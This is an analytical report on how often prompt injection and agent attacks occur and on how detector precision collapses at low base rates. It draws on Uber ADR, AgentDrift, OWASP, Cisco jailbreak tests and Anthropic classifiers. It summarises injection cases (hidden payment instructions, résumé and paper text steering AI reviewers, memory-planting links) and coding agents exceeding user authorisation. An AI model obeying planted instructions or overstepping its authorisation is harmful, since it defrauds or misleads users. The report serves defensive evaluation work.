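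The security company Forcepoint searched the web for similar phrases and found attempts at financial fraud. One page had complete instructions for a PayPal payment, aimed at agents that can spend money, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Another was meant to direct payments to a donation link. Forcepoint also found the same templates on several domains, which it took as a sign of organised tools, but the templates could also come from website owners copying the same published example. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

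### Hidden text in résumés, papers and links

Job applicants have a motive to plant instructions in their résumés because many employers use AI to screen applications. Mohan Zhang and co-authors examined 196,682 real résumés collected over several years by the recruitment software company hireEZ. They found hidden prompt injections in 1.19% of résumés in one dataset and 0.91% in another, according to Search Engine Journal. The researchers describe these figures as conservative and say the share has risen in recent years.

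However, more than 90% of these injections contained no explicit instructions, only blocks of hidden keywords meant to influence the model's assessment. Website owners used the same technique on search engines 25 years ago. If only explicit instructions count as prompt injection, the share of résumés containing one falls from about 1% to about 0.1% or less. Either definition is defensible, but a detector that looks for explicit instructions would miss most of what the study counted.

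Microsoft's security researchers studied a different practice, where companies put a "Summarize with AI" button on their websites. Clicking the button opens an AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt includes a visible request for a summary of the page and a hidden instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. In February 2026, after reviewing AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days, Microsoft reported 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries.

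These 50 prompts don't show how many users were affected. One prompt could have reached ten people or a million, and Search Engine Journal's account gives neither the number of links reviewed nor the number of people who clicked. The instruction can also affect later conversations only if the assistant stores it in memory. The prompts do show that ordinary companies use prompt injection for marketing, which a benchmark limited to theft and sabotage would leave out.

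Other cases became public because someone happened to notice them. In July 2025, reporters found hidden text in preprints (research papers not yet peer reviewed) that told AI reviewers to write only positive reviews. A later analysis identified 18 such manuscripts. In July 2026, a man suing a surgery group in Connecticut hid text in a court filing that told AI systems to agree with him. The court noticed because his filings had more white space than earlier ones. Nobody knows how many similar documents readers have missed, so these cases can't be used to estimate how often such attacks occur.

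How often such instructions appear does not show how often they work. Federico Torrielli and colleagues hid instructions in 100 real papers and gave the papers to ChatGPT and Gemini to review. Instructions to review a paper positively worked more than 98% of the time on both systems, according to Search Engine Journal. In the competition that He and Zharmagambetov describe, only 3.2% of attempts succeeded, but those attackers had to make an agent carry out a harmful action and conceal it from the user, which is much harder than changing the tone of a review.

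### Why OWASP ranks prompt injection first

Security practitioners still consider prompt injection the greatest risk, although few serious cases appear in these counts. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation known for ranking software risks, again put it first in the third version of its Top 10 for LLM Applications, published on 4 August 2026. OWASP acknowledges that prompt injection would not be in the top ten if the list were ordered by raw incident numbers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

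Earlier versions of the OWASP LLM Top 10 relied entirely on practitioners' judgement. In 2026, practitioners' votes made up 75% of the ranking and incident data the other 25%, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026). The security company ReversingLabs says the project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. The project then built classifiers to read the records and found that 6,639 (86%) had enough detail to sort.

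The project leaders kept most of the weight on the vote so that "one noisy year of data" could not overturn practitioners' judgement. As a result, a risk with no recorded incidents can outrank one with the highest possible incident score. Suppose each risk is scored out of 100 on both the vote and the incidents. A risk with 100 from the vote and 0 from the incidents gets 75 overall, while a risk with 60 from the vote and 100 from the incidents gets 70.

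The vote and the incident data agreed on some risks and differed sharply on others:

| Risk | 2025 rank | 2026 rank | Vote and incident data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | High in the vote, few incidents |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | Close agreement |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | Both support the higher rank |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 | Rise driven by the vote |
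| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Near the bottom of the vote, near the top in incidents |

Excessive agency means giving an AI system more power to act than it needs, and unbounded consumption means letting it use too much computing power or money. Misinformation is usually a model error rather than an attack, so OWASP's incident data don't show an attack mix in the sense used here. The result for sensitive information disclosure fits Uber's experience, since this category includes secrets that users accidentally enter into a model.

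OWASP attributes the small number of prompt injection incidents to a "defense effect": security teams work hard to block these attacks, so fewer successful ones reach a public database. This is plausible, but the number would also be small if few attackers were trying, victims didn't notice, or companies didn't disclose successful attacks.

If defences were the main reason, companies should see many failed attempts. Uber's results don't fit this well, because ADR looks for injection attempts as well as successes, and attacks other than leaks were still exceedingly rare. Google's scan also found mostly crude attempts. But neither source covers targeted attacks on customer-facing products, where attackers may try harder, so defences could still be important there.

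Public incident databases also don't record attacks in proportion to how often they occur. An entry in a vulnerability database usually describes a flaw in a product, often one that a researcher found before any attacker did. It counts once whether attackers exploited the flaw a thousand times or never. A harm database depends on people noticing and reporting harm, which is easier with a chatbot's false statement than with a stolen password.

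The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) ranks what it describes as the most critical security risks, not the most frequent attacks. A risk can be critical because the damage would be severe, so prompt injection could rank first even if there were few incidents. It would therefore be a mistake to use OWASP rank to set the proportions of attacks in a simulated traffic sample.

### From a count to an incidence rate

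The number of recorded events of one kind depends on four quantities:

recorded events = N × λ × q × r

N is the number of sessions, λ is the true number of events per session, q is the chance that an event is detected, and r is the chance that a detected event enters the collection. A company that counts from its own logs knows N and can keep r close to 1, but it doesn't know q. For a public incident database, N, q and r are all unknown. Suppose such a database has ten records of each of two kinds of attack. If half of the first kind and 1% of the second are detected and reported, there were actually 20 attacks of the first kind and 1,000 of the second.

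The events in these counts also belong to different stages of an attack:

| Count | Out of | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious web pages, up 32% | 2 to 3 billion pages per snapshot | Someone had published an instruction |
| About 1% of résumés | 196,682 résumés | An applicant had hidden text |
| 50 prompts from 31 companies | AI-related links in email over 60 days | A company had distributed a link |
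| Fewer than 30 Salesforce alerts a day | 1.8 million prompts a day | An agent had behaved unusually |
| Hundreds of exposures at Uber | Perhaps up to 3 million sessions | A secret had left the company |
| 6,639 incidents in OWASP's data | No defined number of systems | Someone had recorded a flaw or a harm |

A malicious instruction on a web page becomes an attempt against a company only when one of the company's agents reads the page, and it succeeds only if the model follows it. Suppose one page in a million has such an instruction, and a company runs 10,000 sessions a day in which agents read 20 pages each. The agents would read 200,000 pages a day and encounter a malicious instruction about once every five days. At the competition's success rate of 3.2%, one of these would work about every five months. At the 98% that Torrielli and colleagues measured for positive reviews, almost every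 one would work.

All the inputs to this example are uncertain. The share of malicious pages is invented, because Google doesn't report one. Agents don't choose pages at random, and an attacker who knows which sites they use can plant instructions there. The success rates come from tests with different goals and attackers. A company could replace some of these guesses with its own data by logging which pages its agents read and searching those pages for planted instructions.

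A count of zero attacks also shows less when the detector misses some. If a company records no attacks of a certain kind in 3 million sessions, and its detector never misses one, the upper limit on the true rate is 1 per million sessions at 95% confidence. If the detector catches only 20% of these attacks, the limit is 5 per million, or one attack every 20 days at 10,000 sessions a day. To find out how many attacks its detector misses, the company would have to examine sessions that the detector didn't flag.

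## What does a detection score mean when attacks are rare?

A security team has to deal with the alerts its detector raises as well as the attacks it misses, and the share of alerts that are real depends on how often attacks occur. When attacks are rare, a detector with excellent benchmark scores can produce mostly false alerts, even if it works as well in the company as it did in the test.

### From recall to precision

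Suppose a company runs N sessions and a share π of them contain an attack. The detector flags πN × recall of the attack sessions. It also flags (1 − π)N × FPR of the harmless ones, where FPR is the false-positive rate. Dividing the true alerts by all alerts gives the precision, and N cancels out:

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × FPR)

If a detector with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% checks 10,000 sessions in a day, 10 of which contain an attack, it flags 9 of the attacks and about 100 of the 9,990 harmless sessions. Only 9 of the roughly 109 alerts are real, a precision of about 8%. The same detector had a precision of 98.9% in the earlier example, where half of the sessions contained attacks.

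The table shows how the result changes with prevalence. The last column gives the false-positive rate at which half of the alerts would be real.

| Attack prevalence | True alerts per 10,000 sessions | False alerts per 10,000 sessions | Precision | FPR needed for half true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 50 | 98.9% | 90% |
| 13.9% (as in ADR-Bench) | 1,251 | 86 | 93.6% | 14.5% |
| 2% | 180 | 98 | 64.7% | 1.8% |
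| 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 8.3% | 0.09% |
| 0.01% | 0.9 | 100 | 0.9% | 0.009% |

The last column follows from the formula. Half of the alerts are true when true and false alerts are equally common, so π × recall = (1 − π) × FPR. Solving for the false-positive rate gives:

FPR = recall × π / (1 − π)

At a prevalence of 0.1%, this is about one false alert per 1,100 harmless sessions. If the team wants nine out of ten alerts to be real, the false alert rate has to be nine times lower, about 1 in 10,000.

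Better recall barely improves precision here. If the detector caught all 10 attacks, precision would rise from 8.3% to 9.1%. Halving the false-positive rate instead would raise it to 15.3%.

A detector with 8% precision can still be useful. A session that triggers an alert has an 8% chance of containing an attack, compared with 0.1% for sessions overall, and at ten minutes per alert, a team could review all 109 alerts in about 18 hours. That may be worthwhile if the nine attacks would have been expensive. But the team needs to know before it buys the detector that it will need two or three analysts a day, and it can't learn this from the recall and precision on a balanced test set.

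### The base-rate fallacy

People often ignore how common something is when they judge what a test result means, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied this idea to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. It gives the example of a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

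Axelsson considered intrusion detection at a hypothetical small site with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users. He assumed that the site produced 1,000,000 log records a day and experienced two attempted intrusions, each of which left traces in about 10 records, so 0.002% of records belonged to an intrusion. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 and perfect detection, about 66% of alarms would be real. With the same false-alarm rate and a detection rate of 70%, which he considered more realistic, about 58% would be real. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, around 2% would be real even if the software detected every intrusion.

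Axelsson also asked how many false alarms a person would put up with. He found no experiments on this in computer security, so he turned to research on people who monitor power stations, paper mills and large ships. It suggested that most operators would have lost faith in an alarm system by the time half its alarms were false. He thought the site's one security officer would soon learn to ignore the alarms, even if there were few enough to investigate them all.

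He then compared his requirement with published test results. Several detectors had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high. The best detector based on known attack patterns nearly met the requirement, though he doubted that the results would hold in the field. He concluded that the main limit on intrusion detection was the ability to suppress false alarms rather than to recognise intrusions.

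The argument is sound, but the figure of 1 in 100,000 depends on Axelsson's assumptions, including probabilities he called subjective, and on what he counted as one event. He grouped each day's log into 100,000 events of ten records each, so his figure allows one false alarm a day. A session with an AI agent is much larger than ten log records, and a company with 10,000 sessions a day could have a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 and still get only one false alarm a day. A false-positive rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the detector counts as one item and how many items it examines a day.

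### Agent detectors at a 2% attack rate

Researchers still mostly test detectors for AI agents on test sets in which attacks are common. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors that look for compromised or abnormal behaviour in records of agents' work. In the test sets that included both normal and abnormal sessions, attacks or anomalies made up between 16.5% and 86.3% of the samples. The share in ADR-Bench, which the audit didn't cover, is 13.9%. None of the eleven evaluations varied the share to measure its effect on the results. Abbasi and colleagues found the evaluations through targeted searches, not a systematic review, so they may have missed some.

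Abbasi and colleagues then measured the effect on AgentDrift, a public collection of 12,536 agent sessions generated by a language model. The sessions involve email, banking, web browsing, coding and medicine. In 5,536 of them, an injected instruction hijacks the agent. The rest are 4,000 ordinary harmless sessions, 1,500 harmless sessions that resemble attacks, and 1,500 failed attacks. The main test used 831 hijacked sessions and 825 harmless ones.

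Their simplest detectors use logistic regression, which adds up weighted features to produce a score. One version combines how often the agent called each tool with ten features of its behaviour, such as the number of calls and the length of the text the tools returned. A more complex detector, a small neural network, also uses the order of the calls. The researchers set each threshold to flag 80% of the attacks in the training data, without looking at the test data.

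To estimate precision at a 2% attack rate, the researchers measured recall and the false-positive rate on the full test set and put both into the precision formula. Discarding attacks to reach that rate would have left only about 17 alongside the 825 harmless sessions. An earlier version of the study did discard attacks, and its margin of error for the logistic regression's average precision was about two and a half times as wide.

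The fourth column below, calculated from the reported rates, shows what each detector's precision would be on the original test set:

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision with 50% attacks | Precision with 2% attacks | Alerts per 1,000 sessions with 2% attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 77.1% | 19.2% | 80% | 7.6% | 203 |
| Sequence model | 68.2% | 4.5% | 94% | 23.8% | 58 |
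| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 79% | 7.3% | 233 |

On the test set, four out of five alerts from the logistic regression would be real. At a 2% attack rate, it would flag about 15 hijacked and 188 harmless sessions in every 1,000, or 12.2 false alerts for each true one. The sequence model would raise about three false alerts for each true one, but it would miss more attacks. At its standard setting, Meta's AlignmentCheck would do slightly worse than the logistic regression.

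Two detectors in the study kept high precision. One reads the full text of each session and flagged none of the 825 harmless ones. The other converts the text of each step into numbers that represent its meaning, then scores the sequence. It wrongly flagged about 0.1% of the harmless sessions, which gives over 90% precision at a 2% attack rate. But Abbasi and colleagues attribute these results to how AgentDrift was generated, which left some wording in certain kinds of session and not in others.

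Even a prevalence of 2% is probably too high for most companies. Estimates from Uber's figures ranged from about 1 to 10 credential leaks per 10,000 sessions, and other attacks were much rarer. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the logistic regression would have a precision of 0.4%, so a team would have to read 250 alerts on average to find one hijacked session. Abbasi and colleagues used prevalences of 1% to 10% for their main results because their test set was too small for lower rates. Precision also depends on how many harmless sessions resemble attacks.

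### Why AUROC hides the problem

The logistic regression has an AUROC of 0.879, which means that, on average, 12.1% of the harmless sessions rank above an attack. In a test with 20 attacks and 20 harmless sessions, that is two or three sessions. With the same AUROC and 1,000 sessions, of which 20 are attacks, it is about 119, and an analyst working down the list from the top would have to read all of them to reach a typical attack.

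AUROC also gives equal weight to every false-positive rate from 0% to 100%, although no team would use most of that range. Consider two hypothetical detectors. Detector A scores 80% of attacks higher than any harmless session and ranks the other 20% randomly among the harmless sessions. Detector B scores every attack higher than 80% of harmless sessions, but ranks attacks randomly among the remaining 20%. Both have an AUROC of 0.90. Detector A can catch 80% of attacks without a single false alert. To catch the same share with detector B, a team would have to accept a false-positive rate of 16%, and at a prevalence of 2%, only 9% of alerts would be real attacks.

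Abbasi and colleagues use a second measure that shows this difference, prevalence-weighted average precision. To calculate it, they lower the threshold step by step. Each time the detector catches more attacks, they take its precision at the chosen prevalence and weight it by the gain in recall:

average precision at π = Σₖ (recallₖ − recallₖ₋₁) × precisionₖ

Here k numbers the thresholds from strictest to loosest, and precisionₖ comes from the precision formula with prevalence π. At a prevalence of 2%, detector A scores about 0.81 and detector B about 0.09. A detector that scored sessions at random would get about 0.02. Ordinary average precision uses the test set's share of attacks as the prevalence, so researchers can't fairly compare results from test sets with different shares. Using the same π for every test set removes the effect of those differences.

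Real detectors show this difference too. On AgentDrift, AlignmentCheck's AUROC of 0.856 is close to the logistic regression's 0.879. At 2% prevalence, however, AlignmentCheck's weighted average precision is 0.089, compared with 0.232 for the logistic regression. The logistic regression is better at ranking some attacks at the very top, which matters to a team that can review only a few sessions a day.

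But a team that wants to catch most attacks would see little difference between the two detectors. At thresholds that catch about 77% of attacks, AlignmentCheck has a precision of 8.3% and the other detector 7.6%. Weighted average precision still averages over many thresholds, while an operator has to choose one. Abbasi and colleagues recommend reporting it together with AUROC and the precision at a fixed threshold, for several stated prevalences. A company that doesn't know its own prevalence can then at least see how much the results depend on it.

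### Zero false positives in 260 tasks

Uber's ADR had the most striking result of this kind. Li and colleagues ran it on ADR-Bench alongside three other detectors. The last column applies the measured rates to 10,000 sessions with 10 attacks:

| Detector | Malicious tasks flagged (of 42) | Benign tasks flagged (of 260) | Precision on ADR-Bench | Precision with 10 attacks in 10,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
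| ADR | 28 | 0 | 100% | 5.5% to 100% |
| ALRPHFS | 17 | 34 | 33.3% | 0.3% |
| GuardAgent | 9 | 30 | 23.1% | 0.2% |
| LlamaFirewall | 8 | 40 | 16.7% | 0.1% |

ADR was clearly better than the others on this benchmark. It had at least 30 fewer false positives than each of them, a gap that chance can't explain. The comparison favours ADR somewhat, since its developers also built the benchmark and adapted the other three systems to run on it. But the other detectors would be unusable at Uber if they performed like this in production. LlamaFirewall, for example, would raise more than 1,500 false alerts in 10,000 sessions and catch about two of the 10 attacks.

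The range for ADR is so wide because a detector can produce no false positives in 260 tasks, as ADR did, even if its true false-positive rate is above zero. If the true rate is p and the tasks are independent, the chance of this is (1 − p)^260, which falls to 5% when p is about 1.15%. The result is therefore compatible with any rate up to about 1.15%, at 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of tasks is a common shortcut that gives almost the same answer. At 1.15%, ADR would produce about 115 false alerts and about 7 true ones in 10,000 sessions, a precision of 5.5%.

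ADR's recall is uncertain too. It flagged 28 of 42 malicious tasks, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 79%. This uncertainty has much less effect on precision, which would stay between about 4% and 6.5% if the false-positive rate were 1.15%.

A larger test could narrow the range. For half of its alerts to be real at a prevalence of 0.1%, ADR would need a false-positive rate of about 0.067%. To show that the rate is that low, at the same level of confidence, Li and colleagues would need to run about 4,500 benign tasks without a false positive. Writing that many by hand would be a lot of work, but Uber's employees run more sessions than that in half a day.

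The limit of 1.15% also assumes that the benign tasks resemble production sessions, but they aren't a sample of Uber's traffic. GPT-4 wrote some of them as variations on existing tasks. Variations on one task may well pass or fail together, so the 260 tasks provide less evidence than 260 unrelated sessions would.

ADR's results on AgentDojo suggest that the choice of benign tasks affects the measured false-positive rate. ADR flagged 3 of the 55 benign tasks in AgentDojo, or 5.5%. If its true false-positive rate were the same on both benchmarks, the chance of all three errors falling among those 55 tasks would be only about 0.5%. Axelsson raised the same issue about the largest evaluation of his time, which used simulated network traffic. He wrote that knowing whether the traffic was representative was crucial to judging how often the detectors would raise false alarms in normal use.

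The wrong version of a detector can have the higher F1 score. When Li and colleagues removed ADR's triage stage, F1 rose from 0.800 to 0.868 because the detector caught more attacks, while false positives rose only from zero to two in 260, or 0.77%. At that rate, in 10,000 sessions with 10 attacks, this version would catch one or two more attacks but raise about 77 false alerts. The difference between zero and two false positives could be chance, so it isn't certain that the version with triage is more precise. Li and colleagues still kept triage in production, where they prefer to limit false alarms.

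### Can false-positive rates be low enough?

The calculations so far mostly use false-positive rates of 1% or more. If a detector had a false-positive rate of 0.01% and a recall of 90%, and the prevalence of attacks were 0.1%, about 90% of its alerts would be real attacks. Some figures from live traffic suggest that developers can get fairly close to that false-positive rate.

The clearest figures come from Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which screen conversations with its Claude models for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* that an early version increased the refusal rate on production queries by 0.38 percentage points, which Anthropic described as not statistically significant. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a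 newer version on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. It flagged 0.05% of queries in a shadow deployment, where a classifier judges live traffic without affecting the answers users get.

The 0.05% includes any real attacks the classifier caught. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for a wider audience, calls it the refusal rate "on harmless queries", but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. Neither source reports how many of the flagged queries were harmless.

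The figure is still useful because false positives can't outnumber flags. If nearly all traffic is harmless, the false-positive rate is at most about 0.05%. With a prevalence of 0.1% and a recall of 90%, half of the alerts would be real at a false-positive rate of 0.09%, so 0.05% is low enough. At a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, though, a false-positive rate of 0.05% would give a precision of less than 2%.

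The flag rate doesn't measure the classifier's precision on Anthropic's traffic, because five flags in 10,000 queries could be five attacks or five harmless chemistry homework questions. It doesn't measure recall either, since a classifier that never flagged anything would have no false positives but would miss every attack. Cunningham and colleagues tested robustness separately by paying people to attack the system, and about 198,000 attempts turned up one serious weakness. This is good evidence that the flag rate isn't low because the classifier lets everything through, but it isn't an estimate of the share of real attacks caught. The classifier's task is also narrower than ADR's, because questions about weapons have a recognisable subject, while an attack on a coding agent can involve any file or command.

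The size of the improvement over the earlier version depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports that the refusal rate fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But when Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the earlier design, it refused 0.073% of production queries, which makes the drop about a third.

Developers achieve such low rates partly by screening in two stages, as ADR also does. In Anthropic's newer system, a first check that uses little compute sent about 5.5% of traffic to a more accurate classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for each stage of a similar system, which decides whether a coding agent may act without asking the user. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the first stage wrongly blocked 8.5%, and the second stage reduced this to 0.4%.

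To see why this works, suppose that 1 in 1,000 actions is dangerous. In 10,000 actions, the first stage would flag about 9 dangerous ones and 850 harmless ones. Dangerous actions would then make up about 1% of the actions reaching the second stage, ten times their share of the original traffic. After the second stage, about 8 dangerous and 40 harmless actions would remain, so precision would be 17%. However, using both stages also misses more dangerous actions. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, the miss rate rose from 6.6% after the first stage to 17% after both.

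The 0.4% applies to single actions. If errors are independent, about 11% of harmless sessions with 28 checked actions would have at least one wrong block. Anthropic can tolerate this because the agent is notified of the block and tries another approach, so a false positive usually causes one retry. A system that sent each blocked action to an analyst would need a much lower rate.

Uber's production results also point to a low false-positive rate. Analysts labelled 49% of ADR's alerts as false positives, so false alerts were about as common as real ones. If real alerts occurred a few times per 10,000 sessions, as the estimates of credential leaks suggest, then so did false alerts, and the false-positive rate was a few hundredths of a percent, far below the 1.15% that the benchmark couldn't rule out. This estimate is rough because Li and colleagues don't give the number of alerts, and analysts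 couldn't keep up with all the alerts about credentials.

Other systems do much worse. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading language models on computer logs and found that on most tasks they often reported harmless activity as attacks.

Developers may also accept more false positives to be safer. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity that it calls "deliberately conservative". The safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. That figure counts sessions instead of queries and includes justified blocks, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.05%.

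Some users can also see a much higher rate of false alerts than the average. The company Vals AI tested Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and let an older model answer whenever Fable 5's safeguards blocked a question. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) reports that the combined score was 93.18%, but fell to 55.56% when blocked questions counted as failures. The safeguards must therefore have blocked at least 37% of the questions. A company whose employees ask mostly about biology would see far more false alerts than the average suggests.

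## Do scores hold when the mix of attacks or the setting changes?

A detector's results also depend on the mix of attacks. The precision formula uses a single figure for recall, which averages over kinds of attack that the detector may catch at very different rates. These rates can also change between settings, for example when agents use tools that weren't in the test.

### New weights change the score

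An overall detection rate or attack success rate is a weighted average of the rates for each kind of attack:

overall rate = Σₖ wₖ × rₖ

Here wₖ is the share of attacks of kind k, so the weights add up to 1, and rₖ is the rate for that kind. A benchmark's designers set the weights when they decide how many attacks of each kind to include.

Li and colleagues give ADR's results on ADR-Bench for each of the five tactics, so it is possible to apply other weights to them. The last column of this table invents a company where half of the attacks abuse permissions:

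| Tactic | Attacks caught | Share of attacks in ADR-Bench | Share in the invented company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access and execution | 13 of 19 | 45% | 30% |
| Permission abuse | 1 of 5 | 12% | 50% |
| Security control bypass | 5 of 5 | 12% | 5% |
| Reasoning and data manipulation | 5 of 9 | 21% | 10% |
| Operational impact | 4 of 4 | 10% | 5% |
| Overall recall | 28 of 42 | 67% | 46% |

The detector is the same in both columns, but its recall falls by about 20 points. If the rates for each tactic are right, recall on any mix of these attacks will be between 20% and 100%, the lowest and highest rates in the table.

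### Two models that swap places

New weights can also reverse the ranking of two systems if each does better than the other on at least one kind of attack. Conley and Chang (2026), of Cisco, provide an example in *Proprietary Problems*. They tested 15 commercial models to see how often attackers could get past their safety training. In a single-turn attack, the tester sends one prompt and scores the reply. In a multi-turn attack, the tester adapts over several messages, for example by rephrasing a request that the model refused.

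Amazon's Nova Micro failed 64.9% of single-turn attacks but only 30.9% of multi-turn attacks. Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from xAI, failed 34.1% of single-turn and 88.3% of multi-turn attacks with its reasoning mode turned off. If m is the share of attacks that are multi-turn, the two models have the same overall failure rate when:

64.91 − 34.06m = 34.15 + 54.15m

This gives m = 0.35, where both models fail about 53% of attacks. Grok fails more often than the other model if multi-turn attacks make up more than 35% of the mix.

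| Share of multi-turn attacks | Nova Micro fails | Grok 4.1 Fast (non-reasoning) fails | Worse model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64.9% | 34.1% | Nova Micro |
| 19% | 58% | 44% | Nova Micro |
| 35% | 53% | 53% | About equal |
| 50% | 48% | 61% | Grok |
| 100% | 30.9% | 88.3% | Grok |

The 19% row is the mix in Cisco's own test, which used 2,006 single-turn prompts and an average of about 466 multi-turn attacks per model. Pooling all the attempts into one score would make Grok look much safer than Nova Micro, only because Cisco ran more single-turn tests. Conley and Chang avoid this by reporting the single-turn and multi-turn rates separately.

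Some rankings don't depend on the mix of single-turn and multi-turn attacks. Claude Opus 4.5 failed 2.2% of single-turn and 11.2% of multi-turn attacks, while GPT-5.4 failed 2.7% and 24.7%, so Claude Opus 4.5 does better under any weighting of the two rates. Other rankings change only when the mix is extreme. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn rate, 7.9%, but it failed about 34% of single-turn attacks, so it would beat Claude Opus 4.5 only if more than about 91% of attacks were multi-turn.

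Changing a model's configuration also moves the crossing point. With reasoning turned on, Grok 4.1 Fast failed 24.0% of single-turn and 43.5% of multi-turn attacks, so it would be worse than Nova Micro only if multi-turn attacks made up more than about 76% of the mix. A company that uses Grok through another firm's product may not know which configuration it is getting.

### What counts as one attack?

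The 35% threshold is less precise than it looks because Cisco's two rates may be measured in different units. The single-turn rate is a share of prompts. The multi-turn rate is a share of "attacks", and there were 6,986 of these in 1,456 conversations, or about 4.8 per conversation. SC Media, a security news site, describes them as multi-turn prompts. Conley and Chang call each one an interactive attempt in which the attacker can adapt across turns, but don't explain how one conversation can contain several.

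The difference matters to a company that counts attackers instead of prompts. If each single-turn attacker sends one prompt and each multi-turn attacker makes 4.8 attempts, multi-turn attempts reach 35% of the total when only about 10% of attackers use several turns. Repeated attempts also raise the chance that at least one succeeds. For Nova Micro, a 30.9% success rate per attempt would give about an 83% chance per conversation if the attempts were independent, which they probably aren't.

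The report doesn't provide the weights either. Conley and Chang argue that multi-turn tests matter because real attackers adapt and try again, which is plausible, but they don't measure how many do. They also chose their prompts partly for their high success rates, and they warn against reading the results as an estimate of real-world prevalence. Cisco ran all 15 models on the same sets of prompts, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But it can't show which model would fail more often in a given product, where the deploying company's instructions and filters would also affect the result.

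### Too few attacks to reweight

To reweight a score, a company needs both the weights and a reliable detection rate for each kind of attack. ADR-Bench can't provide reliable rates because it averages only about 2.5 attacks per technique. If a technique has two examples, its measured detection rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Even if a detector catches both, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate extends down to about 16%.

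Grouping the techniques into tactics helps only a little. Catching one of five attempts at permission abuse is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 1% to 72%. Permission abuse has a weight of 50% in the invented company, so recall there could be anywhere from about 36% to 72%, even if the other four rates were exact. Reweighting increases the uncertainty here because it gives half the weight to a rate based on five cases.

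Cisco's much larger test has the same problem when its results are split by model and harmful topic. Most of these combinations had five multi-turn attacks, so their rates come in steps of 20 percentage points. Conley and Chang say these results rest on too little data to support conclusions about individual models and should only guide further testing.

Measuring a rate to within about 10 percentage points takes up to 96 cases. Doing this for each of 17 techniques would take up to about 1,600 attacks, and ADR-Bench has 42.

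Even with thousands of attacks, reweighting assumes that the detector catches each kind of attack at the same rate in practice as in the test. This assumption is often false for detectors that researchers have tested in more than one setting.

### ADR on a public benchmark

Li and colleagues tested ADR and the three other detectors on AgentDojo as well as on their own benchmark. ADR caught a larger share of the attacks on AgentDojo but also raised more false alarms:

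| Detector | Recall on ADR-Bench | Recall on AgentDojo | False-positive rate on ADR-Bench | False-positive rate on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | 67% | 100% | 0% | 5.5% |
| ALRPHFS | 40% | 84% | 13% | 5.5% |
| GuardAgent | 21% | 71% | 12% | 15% |
| LlamaFirewall | 19% | 97% | 15% | 38% |

The paper explains that ADR "prioritizes precision" on business tasks and achieves perfect recall on prompt injection, where missing an attack is harmful. But it reports that ADR used the same fixed prompts on both benchmarks, with no tuning. The difference must therefore come from the tasks, not from a setting that favoured precision in one test and recall in the other.

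The mix of attacks is probably a large part of why detectors score differently on the two benchmarks. All the AgentDojo attacks are prompt injections, while indirect prompt injection is only one of the 17 techniques in ADR-Bench. This would also explain why Meta's LlamaFirewall caught the fewest attacks of the four detectors on ADR-Bench but the second most on AgentDojo. A company would misjudge LlamaFirewall's recall if it relied on ADR-Bench when it worries mainly about prompt injection, or on AgentDojo when it worries about other attacks.

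LlamaFirewall wrongly flagged 15% of benign tasks on one benchmark and 38% on the other. The mix of attacks can't explain this difference, because false alarms depend on the benign tasks.

### How often does auto mode miss a dangerous action?

Claude Code's auto mode, which decides whether the agent may act without asking the user, has been through more of these tests than most systems. It allows a fixed list of harmless operations, such as reading a file, without checking them. It also allows edits to files inside the project directory, because the user can review them later through version control. The two-stage classifier described earlier checks everything else, including shell commands and web requests. Its input includes the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the text that tools return.

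In the tests described earlier, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of real tool calls and missed 17% of 52 real dangerous actions. Anthropic calls these 52 actions "overeager", because the agent was trying to help but went too far. In a third test, auto mode missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data out of the company.

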